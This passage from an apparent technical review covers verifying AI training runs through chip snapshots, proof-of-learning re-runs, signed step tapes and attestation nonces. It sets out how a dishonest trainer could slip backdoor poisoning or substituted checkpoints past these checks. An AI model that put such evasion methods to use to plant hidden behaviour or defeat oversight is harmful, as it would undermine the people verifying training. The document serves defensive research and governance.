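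The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When the trained model was given that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, for instance hostile or dangerous, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

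These experiments mixed the two kinds of data in one training set. An attacker at step 2,500 would train on the poison first and leave the clean data to segment 3, so the effect may not carry over. A trainer whose state link has failed might hand over the off-record data and show that a model trained on it alone behaves normally. The experiments still weaken that excuse, because the 5,000 lists of numbers would have passed the same test.

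### Counting time and machines

Where no state link exists, a verifier can use the length of the gap between segments to limit off-record training only on the run's own machines. At five seconds a step, a 40-minute gap has room for 480 steps on those machines, or 12% more training than the declaration allows. Other machines can start earlier. The trainer could copy the checkpoint from step 1,500 while segment 2 still has 1,000 steps to run, which takes 83 minutes. In that time, a second cluster of the same size could train the copy for the same 1,000 steps with some of the data replaced. The altered state would be ready when segment 2 stopped, and segment 3 could start almost at once, so a short gap is not evidence of honesty. Even without a second cluster, 40 minutes is far more time than four poisoned steps need, since they would take only 20 seconds.

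Counting machine time has a similar weakness. Four off-record steps on the same machines would raise the example run's honest total from 4,130 steps to 4,134, but so would a crash that happened four steps later. A single crash can easily explain a few extra steps, though not 480. Even if the verifier could measure machine time to within 1%, the margin of error would be about 40 steps.

Power meters have the same difficulty with small amounts, and other limitations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier with a tamper-proof meter. The operator still controls the chips' speed, number format, idle power and the split between declared and covert work, while the meter measures only total power. The analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter can't confirm it.

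*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests only whether the current drawn by a GPU matches declared work. Its detector gives similar scores, from 0.66 to 0.71, to hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI, so it can't identify training specifically. This may not matter in a gap between attested segments, since a trainer who has declared no work for those machines has to explain any activity on them. But the detector only helps with machines that the verifier can measure, and the trainer could use others.

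Accounting works better when the concern is a large amount of training, as under a treaty that limits computation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, let a verifier check the entries, and then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. They call this last step a non-trivial argument. They also warn that trainers could spread a large run over many small sites, so a verifier might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

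### Chips that record what they hold

Shavit's proposal makes the chips themselves keep evidence of training, including training that nobody declared. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in other weights just beforehand.
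2. The software hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the owner can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The owner keeps a full record of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
4. The verifier inspects a random sample of the owner's chips, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a training record that leads to them. The verifier tests the record by re-running parts of it.

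In the example run, weights saved during off-record training would not match any point in the recorded history. A direct edit might itself leave no trace, because the attacker can make it on an ordinary computer. But a snapshot taken later, during segment 3, would contain weights that training from $S_{2500}$ doesn't produce.

Shavit calculates how many chips the verifier has to inspect. Suppose the owner has $C$ chips, each of which can perform $a$ operations a day, and a forbidden run takes $H$ operations over $T$ days. The run then needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, which is a fraction $H/(aTC)$ of the total. If each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average, the chance that it has saved at least one during an inspection period of $T_m$ days is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the two gives the chance $r$ that one randomly chosen chip contains evidence. The run spans $T/T_m$ inspection periods,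 so to catch it with probability $p$, the verifier has to inspect $s$ chips in each period, where

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, 95% of the chips used in a run would save at least one over a 30-day period. For an owner with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, detecting a run the size of GPT-3 (about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations) with 90% probability would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Detecting a run of about $10^{25}$ operations would take only 771, because such a run uses more chips or uses them for longer. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of that size worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

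The formula assumes that the forbidden run lasts at least one inspection period. For training in a gap, it is simpler to work out how many snapshots the chips would save in that time. The table does this for off-record training on 1,000 chips at Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

| Off-record training | Time | Expected snapshots | Chance of finding one in all 1,000 logs | Chance with 100 of the chips inspected |
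|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 25 seconds | 0.03 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 480 steps | 40 minutes | 2.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 4,000 steps | 5.6 hours | 23 | almost 100% | 90% |

If every chip reported its log, snapshots would probably expose a gap full of training, but not the few steps that planted the German backdoor. Taking snapshots more often would help, but each one stops a chip, and the rest of the cluster may have to wait. Shavit leaves small runs and the fine-tuning of existing models out of scope. The proposal also exempts some chips because they do other work, such as climate modelling, which Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish from training. A trainer could use exempt chips to train the copy.

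### How later proposals build on this

Petrie and Aarne add a running count of operations that travels with the data. In their design, a protected device sits between the chip and the network. When the chip sends results to another chip, the device attaches a list of every chip that could have influenced them and how many operations each had performed. Listing the chips separately prevents double counting when results pass back and forth. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes. Exported data can carry a signed certificate with the same information.

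Petrie and Aarne treat anything that arrives without such a count as external data, which is suspect because it could conceal the results of earlier computation. The device hashes it, and then either an auditor has to explain where it came from or the trainer has to wait before using it. In their example, a system stops every workload at $10^{26}$ operations, and a trainer could evade the limit by starting a "new" workload from the old checkpoint. With a three-month delay for external data, reaching $10^{27}$ operations this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

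In the example run, this rule would cover some of the places where a state link is missing. A copy trained on monitored chips would have a certificate with too many operations, and a copy trained elsewhere would have no certificate. An honest restart would pass without delay if the certificate included the checkpoint's hash. The rule would also apply before segment 1, where a segment chain has no earlier segment to compare with. But Petrie and Aarne designed the rule to limit total computation, and four extra steps would hardly change the operation count.

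*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) combines chip logs with other evidence in six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that observe the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. These could be particularly useful against off-record training on hidden machines, since the people who ran it would know about it even if no monitored chip recorded it. The paper only analyses the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is far more than an attacker needs to train off the record between attested segments.

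None of the technical versions is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews such proposals and rates logging weight snapshots as still needing research and development. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and sensor-based layers to be possible to circumvent until there is substantial progress.

### Keeping training out of a model and ruling it out altogether

A complete segment chain can prove that no off-record training entered the model through its saved state, but not that no such training took place. The trainer could have copied $S_{2500}$, trained the copy for another 4,000 steps and kept it as a separate model. If segment 3 continued from the original, every link in the chain would still be valid. A reader of a research paper has no reason to care about the second model, but a government that has agreed to limits on AI development does.

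Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared work was as the developer described it from checking that there was no undeclared work. The second task requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and looking for hidden ones. Shavit notes that publishing records of declared runs doesn't rule out undeclared work, because a company could have trained other models as well.

A verifier who has accounted for nearly all the chip-hours in a country can rule out any large undeclared run but could still miss a substituted checkpoint. Four poisoned training steps would fit easily within the unaccounted chip-hours, and editing the weights directly takes almost no compute. To rule out both large undeclared runs and substituted checkpoints, a verifier has to check the chain of checkpoints as well as the machines.

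Off-record training can also influence a model without passing through a checkpoint. The trainer could generate data with the model trained off the record, declare those data and use them in a recorded segment. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, lists of numbers alone passed on a tendency to answer in German. This kind of transfer requires the two models to have the same starting point, which a copy of the run's own checkpoint might provide. The data commitment would correctly identify the lists, and nobody reading them would see anything wrong. To exclude this route, a verifier has to ask where the declared data came from, as Petrie and Aarne do with external data.

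### What each record detects

The table covers off-record training and direct edits. It assumes that all hashes cover the full training state and that the verifier can hash the released weights.

| Where the change happens | Segment chain | Endpoint statement | Itemised statement | Observed statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two attested segments | Detected | Not detected | Detected if the hashes are honest | Detected |
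| Before the first segment | Detected if the run must start from seeded random weights | Not detected | Detected under the same condition if the hashes are honest | Detected under the same condition |
| Between the last segment and release | Detected | Detected only if the change came after signing | Detected if the hashes are honest | Detected |
| During an unattested conversion | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
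| After a crash that left no signed record | Looks the same as an honest restart | Not detected | Not detected | Detected if the service hashed the checkpoint when the segment saved it |

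## Re-running segments and statistical tests as checks on a gap

A verifier who can't rely on attested hardware can repeat some of the training and check whether it produces the weights in the trainer's record. Researchers have also proposed testing statistics from the run, such as gradient size, and testing what the model remembers of its training data. Most of this work is about trainers who skip steps or use the wrong data, so it takes some care to work out how each method would handle a state swapped between two segments.

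### Repeating part of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps and keeps a list of the examples in each batch, signatures of those examples, and the settings. To check a stretch of $k$ steps, the verifier does the following:

1. Load the weights saved at step $t$.
2. Repeat the next $k$ steps with the recorded examples and settings.
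3. Measure the distance between the result and the weights saved at step $t+k$.
4. Accept the stretch if the distance is at most a tolerance $\delta$.

In the example run, a verifier with a hundredth of the trainer's machines would need about a day and a half to repeat the 250 steps between two checkpoints.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the machine works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different types of GPU add in different orders, and the small differences build up over later steps. The right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the length of the stretch, so the verifier has to calibrate it beforehand. As one rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few single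 updates.

To save work, their verifier sorts the stretches in each epoch by how far the weights moved and re-runs only those with the largest movements. A forger who takes shortcuts tends to leave big jumps. A trainer who resumed from an unrelated run's checkpoint probably would too, since two independently trained models are usually much further apart than 250 steps would take them. But four off-record steps would add little to the movement, so the verifier would have no particular reason to pick that stretch.

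### Forged records that pass

Later researchers forged training records that passed this kind of check and took less work than honest training. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) noted that nobody had yet fixed the weakness and tried to work out what all such forgeries have in common.

In their threat model, the forger has stolen a finished model, knows the original data and code, and wants to invent a training history using less computation than the real training took. They assume that any route to the finished model that doesn't use the model itself takes at least as much computation as honest training, and that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update.

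Some forgers manipulate the training algorithm so that it heads for the stolen model whatever the data are. The recorded weights then depend less on the data than they would in an honest run. Chang and colleagues prove this as an inequality in mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(D;T) > I(D';T')$$

Here $D$ and $T$ are the data and the sequence of saved weights in the honest record, and $D'$ and $T'$ are those in the forged one. Other forgers make up data whose distribution differs from that of real data. Either way, nobody can reconstruct realistic training data from the forged record. The proposed verifier therefore generates artificial data that would reproduce part of the recorded trajectory, trains new models on them and measures the models' accuracy. When several people claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim whose record gives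 the highest accuracy. In experiments, this test identified the real owner even against forgeries that had beaten earlier schemes.

The result doesn't apply well to a gap in a training run. The proof covers only forgers who want to use less compute than the honest trainer. A trainer who substitutes a checkpoint has done real training on real data and has no need to save compute, since a few extra steps take very little. There may also be no rival claimant to compare with. Chang and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the training algorithm as a program whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but manipulated algorithms are less of a worry here if the trainer has to declare the code and settings in advance.

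### Correct training on both sides of a gap

Suppose the trainer swaps $S_{2500}$ for an altered state $S^*$ before segment 3, and truthfully records $S^*$ as segment 3's starting state. A verifier who re-runs both segments from their recorded starting states will get $S_{2500}$ at the end of segment 2 and the recorded final state at the end of segment 3. The verifier could repeat all 4,000 steps without finding an error, because every step was correct and the change happened between two of them.

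Only the state link reveals the swap. Unlike a re-run, it needs no tolerance, because saving and loading a checkpoint involves no arithmetic.

Some schemes record a single state at each boundary, which serves as the end of one stretch and the start of the next. If the trainer records $S_{2500}$, re-running the following stretch won't reach the recorded result, and if the trainer records $S^*$, re-running the preceding stretch won't. This check is weaker than comparing two hashes, because the verifier detects the substitution only after re-running the stretch that doesn't match, and only if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

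Proof-of-Learning works this way, since its record has one list of weights. But the list doesn't include the optimiser's averages, so a trainer could replace them without contradicting any saved state.

SciCheck records the start and end of each segment separately. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't require the segments to join up, or the last one to end at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the committed hashes would fix this, but Nguyen and colleagues leave that to a full implementation. The comparison would cover only the weights.

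Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, describe a system for customers who pay somebody else to fine-tune a model. The trainer commits to one ordered list of states that must begin with the declared initial model and end with the model the customer receives. Adjacent stretches of training share a state. If the re-run needs the optimiser state, the list includes it, and the verifier checks that the re-run produces a consistent one. But Su and colleagues put direct attacks on the optimiser state out of scope, so their results give little evidence of how well this check would hold up.

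*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which is meant for fine-tuning a model that the customer may never see. It divides the run by layer as well as by step, so each block is small enough to re-run in a processor's protected memory. The provider hashes the weights and optimiser state at both ends of every block and sends the hashes to the customer. Jin and colleagues argue that the checks on neighbouring blocks support each other, in a chain back to the original model and the customer's own data. This works only if the hash at the end of each block equals the hash at the start of the next. The published checking procedure compares a block only with its own recorded hashes, so the customer would have to compare neighbouring blocks separately. That takes almost no time, since the customer already has the hashes.

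| System | States recorded at a boundary | Comparison across the boundary | Optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | One set of weights | Shared endpoint | Not among the saved states |
| SciCheck | End and start, separately | Left to a full implementation | At the start of a stretch only |
| OVIG | One state | Shared endpoint | Included, but attacks on it are out of scope |
| AFTUNE | Hashes for both blocks | Needs a separate step | At both ends |

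### The odds of sampling the right stretch

The verifier usually re-runs only a random sample. If the trainer fabricated a share $s$ of the stretches and the verifier re-runs $k$ of them, Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of catching the trainer is at least

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

For a run with 10% fabricated, 29 samples give a 95% chance. A substituted checkpoint is much harder to find, since with shared endpoints it may spoil only one stretch. With one bad stretch in 500 and 20 samples, the bound is

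$$1-\left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{20} \approx 0.039$$

The exact chance is 20/500, or 4%, because the verifier never draws the same stretch twice. In general, the chance of finding a single bad stretch equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so a 95% chance of finding it requires repeating 95% of the training.

| Bad stretches out of 500 | Chance with 20 re-run | Chance with 100 re-run |
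|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 19% | 67% |
| 50 | 88% | over 99.9% |

The SciCheck experiments roughly agree with the formula. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and re-ran ten stretches of 50 steps from each run. The forger trained honestly for part of the run and filled in the rest by copying. When 10% of the run was fabricated, the bound allows at most 35% of runs to pass, and between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network. With 30% fabricated, 2–4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did. The 49% is 22 runs out of 45, and in 21 of those 22 the sample missed the fabricated part. The check also rejected every run in which the trainer had tampered with the gradients or the labels throughout, but such attacks affect every stretch. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of detecting a single bad stretch at 1.5–12%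 in their runs.

AFTUNE has the same difficulty. In an example with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and blocks of four layers, changing 10% of the weights at one step affects a single block, so the customer has to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of finding the change. Smaller blocks improve the odds but slow training. Recording the evidence made fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model 11–28% slower and took 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

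Su and colleagues accept low odds and add a financial penalty. In their cost example, a run of a million steps has 500 stretches, and a committee of five re-runs 25 of them, which adds 14.3% to the computation. A trainer with one bad stretch has a 5% chance of getting caught, and then forfeits a deposit. If the attack saves no training cost, honesty pays better when

$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > (1-p)\,V$$

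where $p$ is the chance of detection, $\eta$ the chance of rejecting an honest trainer, $R$ the payment, $L$ the deposit and $V$ the value of the attack to the trainer. With $p = 0.05$ and the paper's $\eta = 0.005$, the payment and deposit together have to exceed 21 times the value of the attack. A company that sells fine-tuning might agree to that for a small job. It is hard to imagine such a deposit from a government that is breaking a treaty.

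A verifier who knows where an attack must leave traces has a better chance of detecting it. For poisoned data, Jin and colleagues suggest checking only the blocks that read the training examples. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, sampling a tenth of these blocks gives a 97.8% chance of detection, compared with 35.9% for sampling a fifth of all blocks. For checkpoint substitution, the verifier can re-run the stretches on either side of each restart, four stretches of 250 steps in the example run. This can miss the substitution if the hardware isn't attested, because the trainer then decides which states go into the record. A trainer who had continued from both $S_{2500}$ and $S^*$ for a while could record the honest states first and put the jump away from the restart.

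The odds also hold only if the trainer can't predict the sample. SciCheck draws it from randomness that appears only after the scientist has committed to the results. But if the draws are revealed one epoch at a time, a scientist who has seen all $k$ of them knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each stretch an independent chance of selection instead. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training is over, because a provider could otherwise learn the customer's habits by watching when the protected hardware is busy.

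### How much difference to allow

Even if the verifier re-runs the right stretch, a small substitution may fall within the tolerance. SciCheck measures error as the distance between the re-run and recorded weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the stretch. The tolerance for its image classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU operations they used weren't exactly repeatable. One forged run passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65 because the forger had actually computed 35 of the 50 steps in the sampled stretch.

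Four off-record steps at the end of a 50-step stretch would probably cause a smaller error than that. If all the steps were the same size and in the same direction, the error would be 4/50, or 0.08. If their directions were unrelated, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would be about 0.28. Either error would pass at the looser tolerances.

Longer stretches need looser tolerances because rounding differences have more time to grow. Su and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knows the check and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the tolerance allows. When the verifier compared weights by distance, as in Proof-of-Learning, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter language model never succeeded with one-step stretches, but it succeeded 31% of the time with 400-step stretches and every time with 2,000-step stretches. On an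 image classifier, 60% of the attacks succeeded even with one-step stretches.

OVIG compares gradients instead. After the re-run, the verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at both the re-run weights and the recorded ones. It sorts the differences by size and compares them with limits at many percentiles, so that averaging can't hide a large difference in a few places. To set the limits, Su and colleagues re-ran honest training on ten types of GPU and tripled the largest differences they found. With these limits, none of the tested attacks succeeded at any length up to 2,000 steps. The limits rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches, and the rate was highest when the limits and the stretches came from different datasets.

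These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but the verifier still has to open the affected stretch. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't help find it. In one test, the attacker changed all ten targeted predictions of the image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Jin and colleagues also found that, in AFTUNE's training checks, the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor or flipped a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in 16-bit arithmetic. This margin shrinks as blocks get longer. When they checked a finished model's answers in 16-bit arithmetic, there was often no margin, and they recommend at least 32 bits for those checks.

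### Statistics from the run and memory of the data

Re-running would be unnecessary if honest training had a recognisable statistical signature. SciCheck includes a test for such a signature. The verifier first trains a reference model and collects at least 13 statistics at each step, including the loss and the size and spread of the gradients. It then trains a second model to recognise normal sequences of these statistics and uses it to score the submitted run.

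The effective signal, which is the squared mean of the gradient's entries divided by their mean square, is good for detecting flipped signs. Flipping the signs of a random share $s$ of the entries multiplies the mean by $1-2s$ and leaves the mean square unchanged, so the effective signal falls to $(1-2s)^2$ of its normal value. Flipping 30% of the signs reduces it to 16% of normal, and the test caught every such run.

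The statistical test couldn't detect fabricated runs made by copying earlier genuine statistics and adding a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors, and each scored a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scientist also reports the statistics, and so could submit those of a separate honest run. Including the reference run, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model once, while re-running the ten sampled stretches took under 1.5 seconds.

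A substituted checkpoint should be at least as hard to find this way, because the steps before and after the gap are real training and its statistics don't have to be copies. The loss might jump where segment 3 begins, but a few off-record steps needn't cause a noticeable jump.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a different check, based on the fact that a language model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on. Its saved weights therefore carry some evidence of which examples it trained on recently and in roughly what order. A verifier with the weights from step 2,500 could test whether the model is overfitted to the examples from the steps just before. An unrelated or much older checkpoint should fail this test, since it had not just trained on those examples when it was saved.

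Liu and Sharma point out that a model that has memorised all the declared examples may also have been trained on others, and in their experiments the memorisation test couldn't reliably detect added data. Off-record training from $S_{2500}$ creates this situation, because $S^*$ was trained on all the data from segment 2 plus whatever the attacker added. Su and colleagues used a test of this kind as the only constraint on their attack, and 86% of the attempts on the language model succeeded, the same share as with no check.

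### A signed record for every step

Liu and Sharma combine random re-running with a signed record of every training step, which they call a tape. The re-running happens during training, on the trainer's own machines, so it doesn't have to allow for a verifier with different GPUs. For each update, the signing program and the trainer go through these steps:

1. The program records a short summary, or sketch, of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state and hashes of the data batch.
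2. The trainer performs the update, and the program records the new sketch and optimiser hash.
3. The program computes a random number from the record so far and decides whether to challenge the update. In the main experiments it challenged 1% of updates.
4. For a challenged update, the program restores the old state, repeats the declared computation on the declared batch, and compares the sketches and the complete optimiser states. It also records one randomly chosen weight from both results.
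5. The program signs the record, which contains the hash of the previous record, and retires the signing key.

The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will challenge it. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the program also records a full hash of the checkpoint's weights and the values of some weights at random positions.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the sketch covers only part of the information in them. For a weight matrix $\theta$, the program computes $\theta Q$ and hashes the result. $Q$ is a fixed random matrix with $l$ columns, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If somebody changes one row of weights by $\delta$, the sketch stays the same only if

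$$\delta Q = 0$$

Any $l$ rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, so a nonzero change that satisfies the equation must alter at least $l+1$ weights in the row. With $l = 10$, for example, changing ten or fewer weights always changes the sketch, but a carefully balanced change to eleven might not.

The program hashes the optimiser state in $T$ rounds, each time mixing the optimiser's values with fresh random numbers that it keeps hidden from the trainer. Two different states give the same result in one round with probability at most one half, so they match in all $T$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-T}$. For twenty rounds, this bound is about one in a million.

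### What the tape guarantees between steps

Liu and Sharma prove a state-continuity lemma. If the verifier accepts the tape, then for every update $u_i$ and the next update $u_{i+1}$,

$$\theta^{\text{post}}(u_i) = \theta^{\text{pre}}(u_{i+1}), \qquad C_s^{\text{post}}(u_i) = C_s^{\text{pre}}(u_{i+1})$$

where $\theta^{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta^{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after an update and $C_s$ is the optimiser hash. The sketches have to match too. This amounts to a state link between every two steps of the run, and it includes the optimiser state. If the trainer inserted four off-record steps between two recorded ones, the sketches wouldn't match, and the verifier would reject the tape without having to sample the right place.

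The weights can differ even when their sketches match, since a balanced change can leave a sketch unchanged. Liu and Sharma assume as an axiom that the weights stay the same between updates. The signing program has to ensure that the memory buffer holding the weights after one update is the same buffer, with the same contents, at the start of the next. The guarantee therefore depends on a program that watches the trainer's memory on the trainer's own computer. That program shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there a best effort. As a modest test, they gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a valid tape for a model with undeclared training data, and it failed.

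If a trainer declares one batch and trains on another within a recorded step, detection depends on chance. At a 1% challenge rate, the program catches at least one of $m$ such updates with a probability of about $1-0.99^m$. This is 92% for 250 affected updates but only 4% for four, the number used to plant the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences in amounts that earlier research had found effective, and detection was near-certain, but they spread the changes evenly over the run. A trainer who concentrated the poison in a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection.

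The proof is even weaker against a change designed to leave the sketch unaltered. Checking a challenged update then reveals the change only if the one randomly chosen weight was changed, which could be very unlikely in a model with billions of weights. The evidence for the sketch is mainly experimental. On a 100-million-parameter model, Liu and Sharma searched for weight changes that would alter the answers to chosen inputs without altering the sketch or the normal answers. The sketch detected every change they plotted. In a separate test with changes to selected parts of the weights, the changes that escaped detection had almost no effect on the model's output.

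The method adds fairly little overhead. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead is lowest when the GPUs spend much of their time exchanging data, because the program can copy the optimiser state during the exchange. Nobody has yet shown how large the overhead would be on thousands of GPUs.

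### When the training process restarts

The continuity guarantee holds only while the training process keeps running. When the process ends, its buffers are lost, and a new process has to load the weights from a file. Liu and Sharma give no procedure for continuing a tape in a new process. If an update crashes, their software treats all later training as invalid, and the verifier rejects a run that ends early. The verifier's software can save its own progress if the trainer disconnects or a verifying machine fails, but this doesn't restore the trainer's process. If a run were interrupted as often as Llama 3's training was, a tape would rarely last a day.

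The trainer could start a new tape at each restart, with the last checkpoint as its declared initial state. A verifier would then have a set of tapes with gaps between them, and would need to link them like the segments of any other run. The verifier could match the weights, because the old tape contains a full hash of each released checkpoint. The existing hash of the optimiser state couldn't be used for matching, because the signing program discards the hidden random numbers used to compute that hash, so nobody can recompute it from the saved file. To close the gap, the two processes would need an ordinary state link that covers the complete training state.

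## Replaying and recombining old segment attestations

A trainer can also misuse genuine attestations without tampering with the training state. A valid signature doesn't show when the hardware signed a statement, how many similar statements it signed, or which of them belong together. The trainer can therefore use genuine attestations to misrepresent when the machines did some work, how often they did it, or which run it was part of.

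Software update systems have the same weakness, because an old release keeps its valid signature after a newer one fixes its faults. The Update Framework, a specification for securing such systems, lists the attacks it has to withstand, three of which also apply to training records.

| Attack | In a software update system | In the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The client installs software older than a version it already knew about | The trainer presents the state from step 1,500 as the latest after the run has reached step 2,500 |
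| Indefinite freeze | The client keeps getting the same outdated information and doesn't notice | The trainer keeps presenting $A_2$ as the latest attestation while segment 3 is running |
| Mix-and-match | The client accepts a combination of files that were never current together | The verifier accepts segments from two attempts as one run |

The framework prevents mix-and-match attacks with a signed snapshot file that lists the current version of every file describing the software. To prevent replays, an automated process regularly signs a dated statement containing the hash of that snapshot. These defences are mainly meant to stop an attacker between an honest publisher and the client. In a training record the publisher may be the attacker, so somebody other than the trainer has to sign the dated statements. The defences also rely on the client remembering what it saw earlier, and a reader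 who first looks at a run months after it ended has no earlier observations to compare with the record.

A freeze matters to a government that follows a run in progress, because the trainer could claim that the run is still paused at step 2,500 when segment 3 is well under way. The Update Framework's guide *Security* advises that a client should be able to recognise when it may be missing updates. For a training run, the verifier could require a newly signed report from the machines every hour, even during a pause, and treat a missing report as a violation.

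### An old attestation presented as a new execution

Suppose an inspector asks the trainer to repeat segment 2, to check that the machines reproduce the saved state. The repeat should take 1,500 steps, or 125 minutes. The trainer instead hands over the old attestation, $A_2$, and uses the machines for undeclared training during that time. An inspector who already has $A_2$ would recognise the copy. But a trainer who had previously run the segment twice would have a spare attestation that nobody else has seen.

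Sending a new nonce with each request, as in PAL\*M, prevents both the replay and the recombination of old attestations. Chantasantitam and colleagues proved that any attestation the verifier accepts must follow a request with the same operation, inputs and nonce. None of the six properties they proved prevents a verifier from accepting one attestation twice, so the verifier still has to check that the nonce is new.

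The nonce also has to arrive at the right time. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards body's document on how machines give evidence about themselves, warns that a nonce alone doesn't show that the signed facts are recent. A training program could finish segment 2, keep the results in memory and wait for a nonce before signing. If the verifier trusts the program to measure how long ago it loaded the state, the load can be no older than

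$$(t_{\text{checked}} - t_{\text{nonce sent}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{loaded}})$$

The verifier measures the time from sending the nonce to checking the attestation, and the program measures the time from loading to signing, so their clocks don't have to be set to the same time. If the verifier sends the nonce at 14:00 and checks the attestation at 14:02, and the attestation records 125 minutes between loading and signing, then the segment started no earlier than 11:55.

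A simpler rule is that the program must receive the nonce before it loads the state. This guarantees that the segment began after the nonce was sent, whatever the program's clock shows.

### Who supplies the nonce when the verifier arrives later

A reader of a research paper can't send a nonce to a training run that ended months ago. A new nonce would only produce a new signature on old facts, so someone else has to supply one during training. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft on using attestations to obtain certificates, leaves open whether the verifier or the party relying on its verdict generates the nonce.

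Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a value derived from a timestamp, because the verifier in their design doesn't take part in the operation. This is reasonable when the trainer is honest, but the party that requests the operation also supplies the value, and a dishonest trainer could request a segment with any date. So the date has to come from a source the trainer doesn't control.

They make an exception for attesting a model's answers, where a provider could repeat a query until the answer looks good, so the verifier publishes nonces that expire. For training, a nonce must stay valid for at least as long as the segment takes, which is 125 minutes for segment 2. Expiry would prevent the trainer from making one attempt after another, but a trainer with five clusters could still make five at once and keep the best.

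IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) describes a service that could supply freshness markers to many training runs at once. A dedicated system, the Epoch Bell, broadcasts the markers, and each one begins a new period for everyone who receives it. A marker can be a time, a signed timestamp or something like a nonce. If the trainer is untrusted, markers should be unpredictable, because the trainer could otherwise put a future marker, such as next month's date, into an attestation made today.

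Markers can still arrive late. The IETF notes that protecting the messages can reveal dropped or reordered markers but can't prevent delay. A trainer controls the network in its own data centre, so it could keep using an old marker to make new training look old. This might help the trainer if an agreement covered only runs that began after a certain date.

A public log can show when a segment ran by setting an earliest start and a latest end. The log regularly publishes a hash of its contents, which nobody can predict. If the program takes the latest hash as input before loading the state, the segment must have begun after that hash was published. If the log records when the finished attestation arrives, the segment must have ended before that time. With a hash from 09:00 and an arrival at 15:00, segment 3 must have run within those six hours, and a verifier can confirm this years later.

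### Two attempts joined at a shared checkpoint

Suppose a paper reports that a result held in two complete runs with the same declaration. The first is the example run. For the second, the trainer copies the first run's state at step 1,000 and runs only the remaining 3,000 steps, which produce attestations $Q_2$ and $Q_3$. Rounding differences make the final model slightly different. The trainer then presents $A_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ as the second run.

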